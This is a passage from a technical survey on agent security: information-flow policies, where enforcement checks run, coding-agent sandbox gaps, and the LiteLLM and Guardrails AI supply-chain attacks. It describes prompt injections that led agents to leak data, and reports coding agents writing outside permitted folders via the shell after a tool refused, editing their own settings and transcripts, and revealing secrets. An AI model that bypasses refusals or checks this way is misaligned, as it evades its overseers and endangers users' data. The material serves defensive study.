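CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hidden instruction in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

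Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. All these agents ran without data policies, so a rule about recipients might have stopped the email too.

CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, so a plan that lacks a required approval may run for a long time before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests every path against rules such as "nobody disconnects a computer before the incident team approves". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes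 rejects a safe plan.

Planning in advance has two limits. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains, a plan can include branches and loops that depend on later results, but strict separation rules out planning from the data itself. CaMeL also has to trust the first request, one of three gaps that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into that request, the text reaches the privileged model.

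### Checking actions against their history

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, check each of an agent's actions against everything that may have influenced it, without changing how the agent plans. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each one to whatever it depended on. It assumes that a model's output depends on every message in the model's history. This may create unnecessary links that block harmless actions, but it reduces the risk of a missing link hiding a leak.

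Policies are in Datalog, a logic language from database research in which rules derive new facts from known ones. The main rule in their running example is:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

This rule denies an action *a* if it sends data outside and both untrusted input and secret data have influenced it. The company's rule 6 is stricter, because it denies the message even when no untrusted input influenced it. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so one more rule can carry a mark through any number of steps. Evaluation always ends with a single answer, and a denial overrides any permission.

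Palumbo and colleagues list three trusted components: the code that intercepts actions, the code that tracks influence, and the monitor that evaluates the policy. They also assume that the policy matches its author's intent. By the hostile-part test, the services that confirm users' identities belong on the list too, since policies rely on roles. The design guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, as long as every relevant action reaches the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. A raw network connection from the agent's code would bypass the monitor.

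The main test ran GPT-4o, an older model, on AgentDojo and compared two policies on the same engine. The first, from an earlier information-flow design called FIDES, forbids any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's context. The second, from Palumbo and colleagues, allows such an action if the user asked for its effect and its target passes further rules. Each row averages five rounds of 97 ordinary and 949 attacked runs. Every agent saw the user's request again after each set of tool results.

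| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Model picks the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The two FORGE policies stopped attacks about equally well, but one let the agent do nearly twice as much work, so the wording of the rules greatly affects usefulness. Even the better policy lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks by 21 points. The few attacks that still succeeded affected only the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

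The check itself is fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Refusals add more time because the agent has to try again. In a small test with secret files, average running time rose by 35 to 104 per cent, depending on the policy. Refusals can also help agents complete their tasks. In an airline customer-service test, FORGE raised the average success rate across three models from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent.

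### Facts that are only probable

Some rules depend on uncertain facts, such as whether a free-text message mentions a secret project. A classifier gives a probability, and most policy engines turn it into yes or no with a threshold. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose two messages have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of mentioning protected information. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as "no", and the agent may send data based on them. But the chance that at least one mentions it is 59 per cent if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70 per cent if they are not.

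Their method keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest risk consistent with them, however the facts are correlated. For two facts with probabilities *p* and *q*:

- the highest chance that both are true is min(*p*, *q*);
- the highest chance that at least one is true is min(1, *p* + *q*).

In their worked example, an agent redacts file A, joins it to file B and sends the result. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2. Sensitive material from A survives only if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, which has a probability of at most 0.1. The total risk is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.2, or 30 per cent. If the facts were independent, it would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018, or 27.2 per cent. A company that blocks anything at 30 per cent or above would block the message under the first calculation but send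 it under the second.

The exact calculation doubles in size with each added fact, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that may overstate the risk but never understates it. On two sets of recorded agent runs, it caught every case above the chosen limit, and at least 98 per cent of its refusals were correct. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. A method that assumed independence missed up to 40 per cent of these cases.

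These results show that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would stop. The probabilities in these runs were random numbers, and a refusal counted as correct if it matched the exact calculation. The tests also left out runs that were too complex for the exact calculation. On long runs the calculated risk can climb towards 100 per cent, and the monitor would then refuse everything.

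The method also assumes that attackers can't change the error rates. If a redaction tool passes 100 tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at most about 3 per cent of the time, but only on material like the test material. An attacker who writes the text can look for text that makes the tool fail. For text from strangers, the company would be safer using such scores only to add refusals.

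### Who writes the policy

Every guarantee in this approach depends on rules that someone has to write and maintain. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still struggles with such rules and is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about them.

Even a clear instruction leaves questions open. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of an agent hired to test all the subdomains of a client's website. Someone has to decide whether this includes a subdomain that another company hosts, or a page that redirects elsewhere. The company's rule 1 has the same problem if a mailing list for colleagues also includes a contractor. Without a written policy, these questions still come up, but the agent's model settles them separately in each conversation and nobody reviews the answers.

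Carefully written rules need not block legitimate work. *TACT-Bench* (2026) derived rules by hand from a written policy and replayed 116 tool calls from correct solutions against them. The rules applied to 27 of the calls and blocked none. This is a small sample of known good behaviour, so a real deployment would probably produce some unexpected blocks.

A model can draft the rules, but any mistakes it makes end up in the policy, which puts the model back in the TCB. Palumbo and colleagues use a model to translate written instructions into Datalog and acknowledge that it may leave out a condition or invent one. They check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. Software can also search the rules for contradictions. If a person then reviews the rules before anyone uses them, security depends mainly on that review, and the model never sees untrusted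 text while drafting. A policy that a model writes anew for each task gets no such review, so Palumbo and colleagues require a fixed policy and accept that it can't adapt to unforeseen tasks.

### What a refusal gives away

Taint tracking does not cover what an agent learns from refusals. One refusal reveals little, but Chinaei points out that repeated attempts can show which files exist and which are protected. A hijacked assistant could try one file number after another and learn which of the company's files are confidential.

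Chinaei's system blocks the tool call that follows a refusal, which would also stop an agent from correcting an honest mistake. Palumbo and colleagues instead tell the agent why FORGE refused. In their test of a drug-safety system, agents received 40 refusals, obtained the missing approvals, and still answered correctly in all 15 trials.

The company keeps its uniform refusal and limits how many messages the assistant may propose in one task. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so a limit of ten proposals caps the leak at ten bits. The time an answer takes can reveal more, since a refusal from the rules is instant and one from the employee takes longer. The enforcement point could hide this difference by delaying its answers, which would slow the task somewhat.

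### Harmful content in permitted actions

A fixed rule can confirm that a payment goes to an approved account even when no one owes the money. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent exploited this gap. The user had told the agent to pay whatever a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Google DeepMind reported the same case among CaMeL's failures and considered it outside what CaMeL was meant to prevent. Similarly, the hand-written rules in *TACT-Bench* don't take the conversation as input, so they treat a request to a verified contact as correct even if something said earlier makes it improper.

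David and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the content of permitted actions. They suggest checking that content separately, but admit that an attacker can get around the checks. Narrower actions leave less content to check. If the assistant could answer questions about deliveries only by attaching the current schedule to a standard sentence, an attacker would have no free text for a false date or a fraudulent link. For replies that need free text, the company still depends on the guard model and on the employee who reads the message.

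## Where the check runs, who can change it and which keys it holds

The company's policy engine can stop a forbidden email only if the email has to pass through it and the assistant cannot edit the rules or take the mail key and send the email itself. These conditions depend on where the check runs, who can write to its files and which component holds the keys.

### Five places for a check

A designer can put a check in the agent's prompt, inside one tool, in the agent's own process, in a separate proxy or in the operating system. Checks closer to the operating system are harder to avoid, but they have less information about what the agent is doing.

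| Place | Routes it covers | What the agent could alter | What the check can understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None reliably, because the model may ignore the rule | The rule's effect, since other text can override it | The whole conversation |
| One tool | Calls to that tool | The tool, if the agent can replace it | The details of that tool's work |
| Agent's own process | Tool calls, but not what a called program does next | Anything in shared memory, and any settings it can write | The whole tool call and the user's request |
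| Separate proxy | Traffic that has no other way out | Only the requests it sends | Named fields, such as a recipient |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections on that machine | Nothing, unless it has administrator rights | Paths, programs and addresses, but not purposes |

A rule in the prompt, such as "stay in this folder", is applied with the most context, because the model applying it has read everything. But the rule reaches the model in the same stream of text as the content it should guard against, such as a stranger's email. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) graded common defences against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Rules in the prompt failed all three. Training a model to rank some instructions above others partly met the requirement that the check always run, and failed the other two. Fixed policy languages and sandboxes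 around the whole agent met all three, at least in design.

A check inside a tool can inspect exactly what that tool is about to do, but it doesn't cover other tools that can do the same thing. A check in the agent's process can inspect every tool call, but it depends on the name in the call leading to the right program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious add-on could replace a trusted tool with its own version, so that the agent asks for a safe operation and gets a different one. The paper recommends a tool list that can't be changed while the agent runs, with a record of where each tool came from.

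A proxy is a separate program that traffic passes through on its way to another service. Cloud systems already put one beside each service to encrypt connections and limit the number of requests without changing the service. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes gateways that do the same for tool calls and can hold back irreversible ones until someone with more authority approves. Someone first has to decide which calls are irreversible, because tools are described in ordinary language, without a declaration of their side effects. In the paper's example, an agent responds to "clean up old records" with a call that deletes records in bulk. A proxy can check how many records the call covers, but it can't determine what the user meant by "old".

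The lowest layer is the operating system's kernel. A program can't open a file, start another program or connect to a server without making a request to the kernel, called a *system call*. *ClawLess* (2026) checks these calls, so its check also covers scripts that the agent writes and runs. Its policy uses terms such as "read" and "write", and its designers had to map each term to the system calls it covers. Some calls need different permissions depending on their details. The mapping is practical because the system-call interface has hardly changed for years.

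A system call contains little information about its purpose. *AgenticOS* (2026) points out that calls to open a file or connect to a server are neutral by themselves, yet a program can combine them to do things far outside its task. If the assistant reads a file and then contacts the mail server, the kernel can't determine whether it is sending a delivery schedule to a supplier or a customer list to an intruder.

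Ordinary computers divide such decisions between layers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a web browser. The operating system decides which folders the browser may write to, and the browser decides which cookies to send to which website. Agents lack these intermediate layers because they turn a very general request directly into low-level actions.

Zou and colleagues propose joining the top and bottom layers in AgentKernel. A policy check first examines the tool call, including who made it and where its data came from, and produces a list of what the tool may do. The kernel enforces that list from the moment the tool starts, so even a tool that passed the check can't open files or start programs that aren't on the list. The code that writes the list would be in the TCB by the hostile-part test, since it could write a list that allows too much.

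The company uses a simple version of this division. Its policy engine can interpret recipients and attachments, while the kernel only has to block any connection from the assistant's process to the mail server. The kernel's rule requires no knowledge of email and makes the policy engine hard to bypass. Toyoda and colleagues found that five of the 15 paths they counted avoid every check above the kernel, and the rule helps with that problem too.

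### What coding agents have in place of an operating system's protections

Processors run code at numbered privilege levels. The kernel runs at ring 0, the highest, and ordinary programs run at ring 3. Li and colleagues argue that a coding agent now does much of an operating system's work, such as managing files, starting programs, loading extensions and resuming saved sessions. But the whole agent in effect runs at ring 0, because everything its model produces runs with the user's full authority, whether it was prompted by the user's request or by a stranger's web page.

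To find out what agents are missing, researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature.

| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Carried over intact | 11 |
| Present, but the protection relies on the model's obedience or another route avoids it | 26 |
| Present, but works so differently that the usual reasoning fails | 14 |
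| Missing | 65 |

Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the computer. The missing ones include separate privilege levels, resource limits, and a way to undo a half-finished series of steps.

The count is a rough guide to danger because it weighs a missing debugger the same as a missing privilege level, and because the surrounding computer can supply some of what the agent lacks, such as a memory limit. Li and colleagues also based 84 of the verdicts on their own analysis of designs and documents, without a test or published case to support them.

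The researchers checked another 25 mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three agents used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in containers with no internet connection. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls, which showed what each product blocks regardless of what the model does. In others, the model made its own choices, and they repeated each test five times. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms and made it more precise for seven. For the other two, they changed their verdict from "missing" to "present but weak".

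The main finding about placement is that these products check individual tools, not the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working folder, even in *bypass mode*, which switches off permission requests, but the shell could still write there. When the model made its own choices, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. The test involved no attacker, and the model used the shell to finish its task.

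Network access followed the same pattern. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but a shell command could reach an internal server in all three products. Given the choice, the model reached the server in five of five runs in Codex CLI, one of five in Gemini CLI and none in Claude Code, where it never tried. All three products ran the same model, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools each one gives it. A company can't rely on these choices, because the next version of the instructions may change them.

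Delegating part of a task to a helper agent doesn't reduce privilege either. In all 45 runs, the helper could write outside the working folder exactly when its parent agent could. A helper that only has to summarise a web page may therefore have all of its parent's permissions.

The scripted runs are stronger evidence than the runs with a real model, because a script gives the same result each time, while five out of five with a real model is consistent with a true rate as low as 57 per cent. The experiments tested whether boundaries hold, not how often attacks succeed. They cover particular versions without an interactive user, and Li and colleagues have told the vendors about several of the weaknesses, so some results may already be out of date.

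A company that wants to keep files inside a folder has to put the check at a point that both the file tool and the shell pass through. Codex CLI does this by default with a kernel-enforced sandbox.

### Settings the agent can edit

A check that covers every route still offers little protection if the agent can change the check's rules. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents could write to their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in a stricter mode that permits file edits. They didn't test whether the new settings then took effect.

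An agent's saved notes deserve the same protection as its settings. When the agent wrote text to a memory file, all three products included that text in the model's input in the next session. They included notes from the user's personal file in every project. Deleting the file didn't fully remove a note, because the session's transcript still had a copy. If an instruction from a stranger's email or web page gets into these notes once, it can influence work unrelated to that email or page.

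An agent may also be able to change its rules without writing to a file. Coding agents let plugins and remote services answer permission requests for the user, and according to Claude Code's documentation, such an answer can't override the operator's prohibitions. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) shows that this holds for each decision but can fail over a whole session, because an answer could also change the policy for later decisions. A remote service with no access to the operator's files could therefore remove the protection on a project's secrets. The agent could then read them in that session and the next, even inside the vendor's strict sandbox.

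Fei and colleagues analysed thirteen permission designs in ten agent systems and correctly predicted in every case whether the operator's restrictions would survive. For four of the systems, they recorded the prediction before running the product. The weakness seems rare in practice so far, since only two of 2,227 marketplace plugins send policy updates. But some existing services, including Claude Code's Remote Control feature, would pass on the removal of an operator's restrictions.

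The company protects its settings in three ways. The rules, the contact list and the thresholds are in files that belong to a separate user account, and the kernel prevents the assistant's process from writing to or replacing them. An administrator changes them on a separate internal site, where a second administrator has to approve the change. The consent window can return only "yes" or "no" for one recipient, file and text. Nothing that happens in the assistant's session, including the employee's answer, can change the rules.

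Changes that only add restrictions could safely go through a simpler process, for the same reason that any program may impose Landlock rules on itself. For example, the assistant could ask to block a suspicious contact for the rest of a task.

This arrangement slows ordinary work. An employee who needs to write to a new supplier has to wait for two administrators to add the address. If that takes a day, someone will propose dropping the second approval during a busy week.

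### A log the agent cannot edit

A log helps an investigator only if the agent couldn't have changed it. Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. Gemini CLI didn't rewrite its transcript, but only because a filter happened to block that kind of command.

These transcripts are also an input, because the product loads the old transcript when a user resumes a session. In all eight runs on each product, a forged entry in the right format reached the model as if the user had written it. Anyone who can edit a saved session can therefore give the agent instructions without a prompt injection. The products did not restore the session's earlier permission mode, which limits the damage somewhat.

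Li and colleagues call for an *append-only* log outside the agent, where programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. They also want each entry to identify the input that led to the action, so that an investigator can trace a harmful email back to a particular web page. The company's enforcement point sends each entry to a second machine that accepts new entries and has no command for removing old ones. Each entry now also includes the version of the rules used to reach the verdict.

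An attacker who takes over the enforcement point can omit or falsify new log entries, but earlier entries stay unchanged. The mail server keeps its own record of what it sent, and a nightly program compares the two records. A message that appears only in the mail server's record must have bypassed the check or the log.

The log also needs a reliable clock. In the experiments, a false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. But they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. The framework should therefore take the time from its own machine when it writes an entry or decides whether a permission has expired.

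### Why gateways collect keys

With a model gateway, each application in a company needs one limited key for the gateway instead of a key for every AI provider, and only the gateway has the providers' keys. The company can then set spending limits, change providers and cut off one application without affecting the others. Fewer copies of the providers' keys exist, but a thief can find all of them in one place. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) explains that this is why a gateway such as LiteLLM holds the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems.

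Gateways also tend to take on other jobs, because all the traffic already passes through them. The security vendor Penligent says a gateway may log prompts and answers, run guardrails and pass calls to outside tools. In LiteLLM, the *master key* is the administrator's key and can create others. An intruder who takes over the gateway could therefore get the keys and control what the agents do.

A guardrail inside a gateway can leak keys with no attacker involved. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that if a customer's guardrail returned the whole request it had checked, the log could include that request's access keys in plain text. Administrators could see the keys in the spending records, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system. The guardrail didn't need the keys to judge a message, so the gateway could have removed them before sending the request to the guardrail.

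The code that decides who may use a gateway can also be faulty. In 2026, LiteLLM fixed one flaw in the part that verifies keys and another that could let someone without a login reach the management functions under three specific conditions. A later review by the security firm Trail of Bits led to further fixes.

### How one forgotten key led to a malicious release

On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published a version of the gateway that stole passwords and keys. Two days later, Jensen and Wang (2026) traced the attack for the company in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

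The attack began on an experimental platform for agents that proposed changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub. On May 27, someone at the company accidentally put a settings file containing the platform's master key in a public GitHub repository. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked 136 days later, on October 10, when an attacker used it to enter the platform.

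The platform used a *token* to submit its proposals. A token is a string that proves to a service that a request comes from an authorised account. This account belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited the token to submitting proposals. The attacker copied it and gained control over all the company's repositories. GitHub also treated the token as having passed two-factor login, so it didn't ask for further proof before sensitive changes.

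That evening, the attacker used the automated build system to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker deleted the records of these runs within minutes.

On October 21, the attacker tried to make the release system take its code from a lookalike repository. A protection blocked the change at first because it needed approval from a small group of people, which the attacker couldn't get. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch the protection off.

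Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release and a special account approves it. That account works only from a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and a second stolen token to approve it.

The package appeared at about 11:40 UTC. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06, and the Python Package Index, the public library from which most users install LiteLLM, blocked it at 13:23. By then it had about 49,000 downloads, according to an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims is probably smaller. Within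 about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen cloud credentials could reach. By late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

The malicious version also searched the gateway's database for the providers' keys, so the theft of LiteLLM's own keys led to the theft of its customers' keys.

### What would have broken each link

| Link in the chain | Measure that would have broken it |
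|---|---|
| The published master key still worked in October | A key that expires within days, or immediate revocation of any key found in public |
| The agent platform had an owner's unrestricted token | A token limited to proposing changes, or a separate key holder that submits the proposals itself |
| The build system had engineers' tokens | Separate tokens for each build job, valid only while it runs |
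| The owner's token could switch off the protection | A second person's approval for any change to the rules, on a system that the token can't control |
| Two stolen tokens could publish a release | Two independent approvers, one of them on a device outside GitHub |

Short-lived tokens would have given only limited protection, because the attacker could have gotten new ones from the platform for as long as the master key worked. The attacker took the owner's token on October 10 and was still using it eleven days later. Had it expired after an hour, the attacker would have had to go back for another. A *scoped* token permits only certain actions, and stealing it repeatedly would not permit any others. If the platform's token had only allowed changes to be proposed, the attacker could not have used it to switch off the protection.

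A scoped token still leaves some risk, because an agent that proposes code may need to create branches, and a new branch may start build jobs. LiteLLM would also have had to keep its engineers' tokens away from those jobs.

A separate key holder, a small program on another machine, would have kept the token off the platform. The platform would send each proposed change to the key holder, which would submit it to GitHub and return the result. Someone who broke into the platform could still submit bad proposals, but would find no token there to steal. The key holder would be in the TCB, but it would do one job and contain far less code than a platform for running agents.

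The relaxed release rule is the most visible mistake, but correcting it would not have been enough. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have been more conspicuous in the logs. Requiring approval from the office device would have stopped this attacker only if the owner had been unable to change that requirement.

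The two approvals were also not independent, because one attacker had collected both tokens from one organisation's systems. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker has a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing any given engineer's token. If a release needs two named engineers and the thefts are independent, the attacker gets both tokens with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. If any two of ten engineers can publish, the chance is 1.6 per cent, about forty times as high, because there are 45 possible pairs. If all the tokens are in one build system, an attacker who breaks into it gets them all, and the second approval adds almost no protection.

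LiteLLM tightened its release process after an attack in March. In April, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, described running the release stages in separate environments, so that one compromised stage would be less likely to give access to the others. The October attacker got in through the agent platform, a different system whose token gave control of the whole process. By the hostile-part test, that experimental platform was in the TCB of every LiteLLM release from the day it received the owner's token.

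### The company's mail key

The company's mail key has two of the same faults. It never expires, and it allows sending mail as any employee. The company now moves it to a key holder on a separate machine. For each message that the policy engine allows, the key holder gives the enforcement point a five-minute token for sending as one employee. The mail server decides when the token has expired, so a false time on another machine can't extend it.

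Commercial services work in a similar way. Okta, which sells identity-management software, offers a vault that replaces permanent keys with short-lived tokens. Okta can also tie a token to a second secret held by the program that requested it. A thief who copies only the token then can't use it elsewhere, but an attacker who controls the program can use both.

Running the enforcement point as a separate process doesn't protect its tokens if it shares a user account with the assistant. Li and colleagues found that in all three products they tested, one process could read the secrets of another process run by the same user. When the researchers asked for such a secret, the model revealed it in all five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI, the model withheld the secret each time, but the product didn't enforce this. The company therefore gives the enforcement point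 its own user account.

The key holder replaces the mail key on the list of trusted parts, so the list stays at nine. An attacker who takes over the enforcement point can still request tokens and send forbidden mail while the takeover lasts. But the key holder issues only as many tokens per hour as the staff normally need, and the attacker gets no key that still works a month later. If these limits reduce the damage per user in a takeover from five times that of an ordinary leak to twice that of an ordinary leak, the break-even chance of a takeover in the earlier invented example rises from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent a year.

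## Plug-ins, packages and updates

The company's list of nine trusted parts has one line for the update channel, but that line covers many people and programs. A guardrail framework runs every library it loads alongside its own code, so a hostile library can change a verdict as easily as the framework's own code can. By the hostile-part test, the TCB also includes everyone who can publish a new version of those libraries, the *build system* that turns their source code into installable packages, and any tool that runs inside it.

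DepScope's *guardrails-ai* lists 55 packages that version 0.10.0 of the open-source library Guardrails AI depends on, including LiteLLM. In early 2026, LiteLLM's build system ran the vulnerability scanner Trivy, which had its own build system and tokens. Users of Guardrails AI, many of whom had probably never heard of Trivy, therefore relied on its maintainers to keep those tokens secure.

### Three ways into Guardrails AI

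Guardrails AI's checks come as small modules called *validators*. Users could fetch them from the project's online catalogue, the hub, and list the ones they wanted in a specification file. Both the file format and the hub had serious flaws, and in May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of the library itself.

| | Specification file | Hub installation | Malicious release |
|---|---|---|---|
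| Official record | CVE-2024-45858 | CVE-2026-31233 | CVE-2026-45758 |
| Cause | The library ran part of the file's text as code | The installer ran a script named by the downloaded package | An attacker published a package with stolen secrets |
| Versions affected | 0.2.9 to 0.5.9 | All up to 0.6.7 | 0.10.1 |
| Severity, out of 10 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Status | Fixed in 0.5.10 | No fixed version listed; maintainers retired the feature | 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 are clean |

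A specification file looks like a list of settings, so few users would think of it as a program. But the security firm HiddenLayer discovered that such a file could run its author's code with the user's rights. A company that wrote its own files ran little risk, and the main danger was a file from someone else, such as one recommended on a forum. HiddenLayer first contacted the maintainers on July 8, 2024, and they released a fix on September 17, according to its *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024). HiddenLayer gives 0.5.0 as the last affected version, but OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, extends the range to 0.5.9. Another flaw in the same file format that summer could leak the contents of internal files (GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024)).

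The hub flaw was in the installer. Each package came with a short description of its contents that could name a script, and the installer ran that script without checking it (NVD's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026)). An attacker had to publish a package on the hub and wait for somebody to install it. The severity score of 9.8 is based on the victim doing nothing, so it looks a little high.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) listed no solution as of mid-June, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) still listed no fixed version at the start of July. Both give 0.6.7 as the last affected version, but it is unclear whether later versions that kept the installer were safe or had not been checked. Guardrails AI began retiring the hub installer with version 0.11.0, set a final cutoff of August 6, 2026, and moved its validators to the Python Package Index (PyPI). The validators now benefit from PyPI's upload dates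 and malware reports, but their code still runs with the framework's rights.

The malicious Guardrails-AI release reached PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on May 11, 2026. Researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI then blocked installation of the whole project, according to the maintainers' account in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, citing the maintainers, traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub token. The attacker used the token to start build jobs that exposed the project's publishing secrets.

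Gurucul compared version 0.10.1 of the library with 0.10.0 and found about 15 added lines, all in one file. On Linux, the added code ran as soon as a program loaded the library, and it downloaded and started a second program from an outside site. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the release to a worm that steals passwords and keys and uses them to infect every package they unlock.

The maintainers found no requests from version 0.10.1 to their own servers, and no sign in their logs that user data had left through those servers. This is weak reassurance, because the malicious code contacted other servers. The maintainers told everyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised and replace every key on it, and announced that all hub keys would stop working on May 13. At first the only remedy was to go back to 0.10.0, but NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* now lists 0.10.2 as clean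 too.

The malicious version probably affected few users. According to DepScope, the library has about 54,000 downloads a week, or roughly 650 in an average two hours, and only installations that took the newest version got the malicious one.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Two months earlier, attackers had reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security tool. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, says they exploited a misconfiguration in the tool's automated builds in late February 2026 and stole a token with broad permissions. The company disclosed this on March 1 and replaced its keys, but it missed some that still worked. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that Aqua later acknowledged the attackers may also have seen some of the new keys.

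On March 19, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also tampered with two add-ons that run Trivy inside other projects' builds. A project's owner can attach a *tag*, such as a version number, to a piece of code and later move it to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on one add-on, and all seven on the other, to malicious code. A build that had used one of these tags for months therefore ran the malicious code the next time it started. The malicious code stole keys and then let the normal scan run, so the results looked normal.

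LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised copy of Trivy, and the attackers obtained its token for publishing on PyPI. On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, they published LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 13 minutes later 1.82.8. They uploaded both straight to PyPI, so the malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code. The malicious code ran when the gateway started and, in 1.82.8, also whenever any Python program started on the same machine. It collected passwords, cloud keys and AI provider keys.

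A researcher discovered the malicious code partly by luck. A bug made the code start so many processes that machines ran out of memory, which the researcher noticed while testing a plug-in that had installed LiteLLM indirectly. Trend Micro thinks the theft could have continued for days or weeks without the bug.

The packages were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but PyPI's report on the LiteLLM attack gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, about half of it before anyone reported them. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and gives a detailed timeline.

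PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whatever version was newest.

### Why a scanner could reach the publishing token

A scanner has to read widely to find problems, so it often has access to settings, files and *environment variables*, the named values that a system passes to each program it starts. Developers often store passwords in these variables for convenience.

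Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe how this exposed LiteLLM. All the steps of its build shared one environment, which held long-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI and two other services. The build also installed the newest version of Trivy each time. Trivy needed access to LiteLLM's code to scan it, but not to the tokens. Any other tool in the build could have taken them too. The company's first design had the same fault, because the assistant shared a process with the mail key.

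The most direct remedy is to run the scan on a machine that has no secrets, which LiteLLM's separate release environments now allow. LiteLLM also moved to *trusted publishing*, in which PyPI gives an approved build job a short-lived token. A stolen token soon expires, but hostile code inside the job can still use it immediately.

Stored tokens have attracted attackers before. In 2025, attackers changed the build instructions of many projects so that the builds would send out the projects' publishing tokens. PyPI cancelled the affected tokens and found no sign that the attackers had used them there (PyPI, 2025).

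### Pinning versions and hashes

*Pinning* means specifying exactly which version of each package to install. It is most reliable with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned dependencies and was not affected by the March attack.

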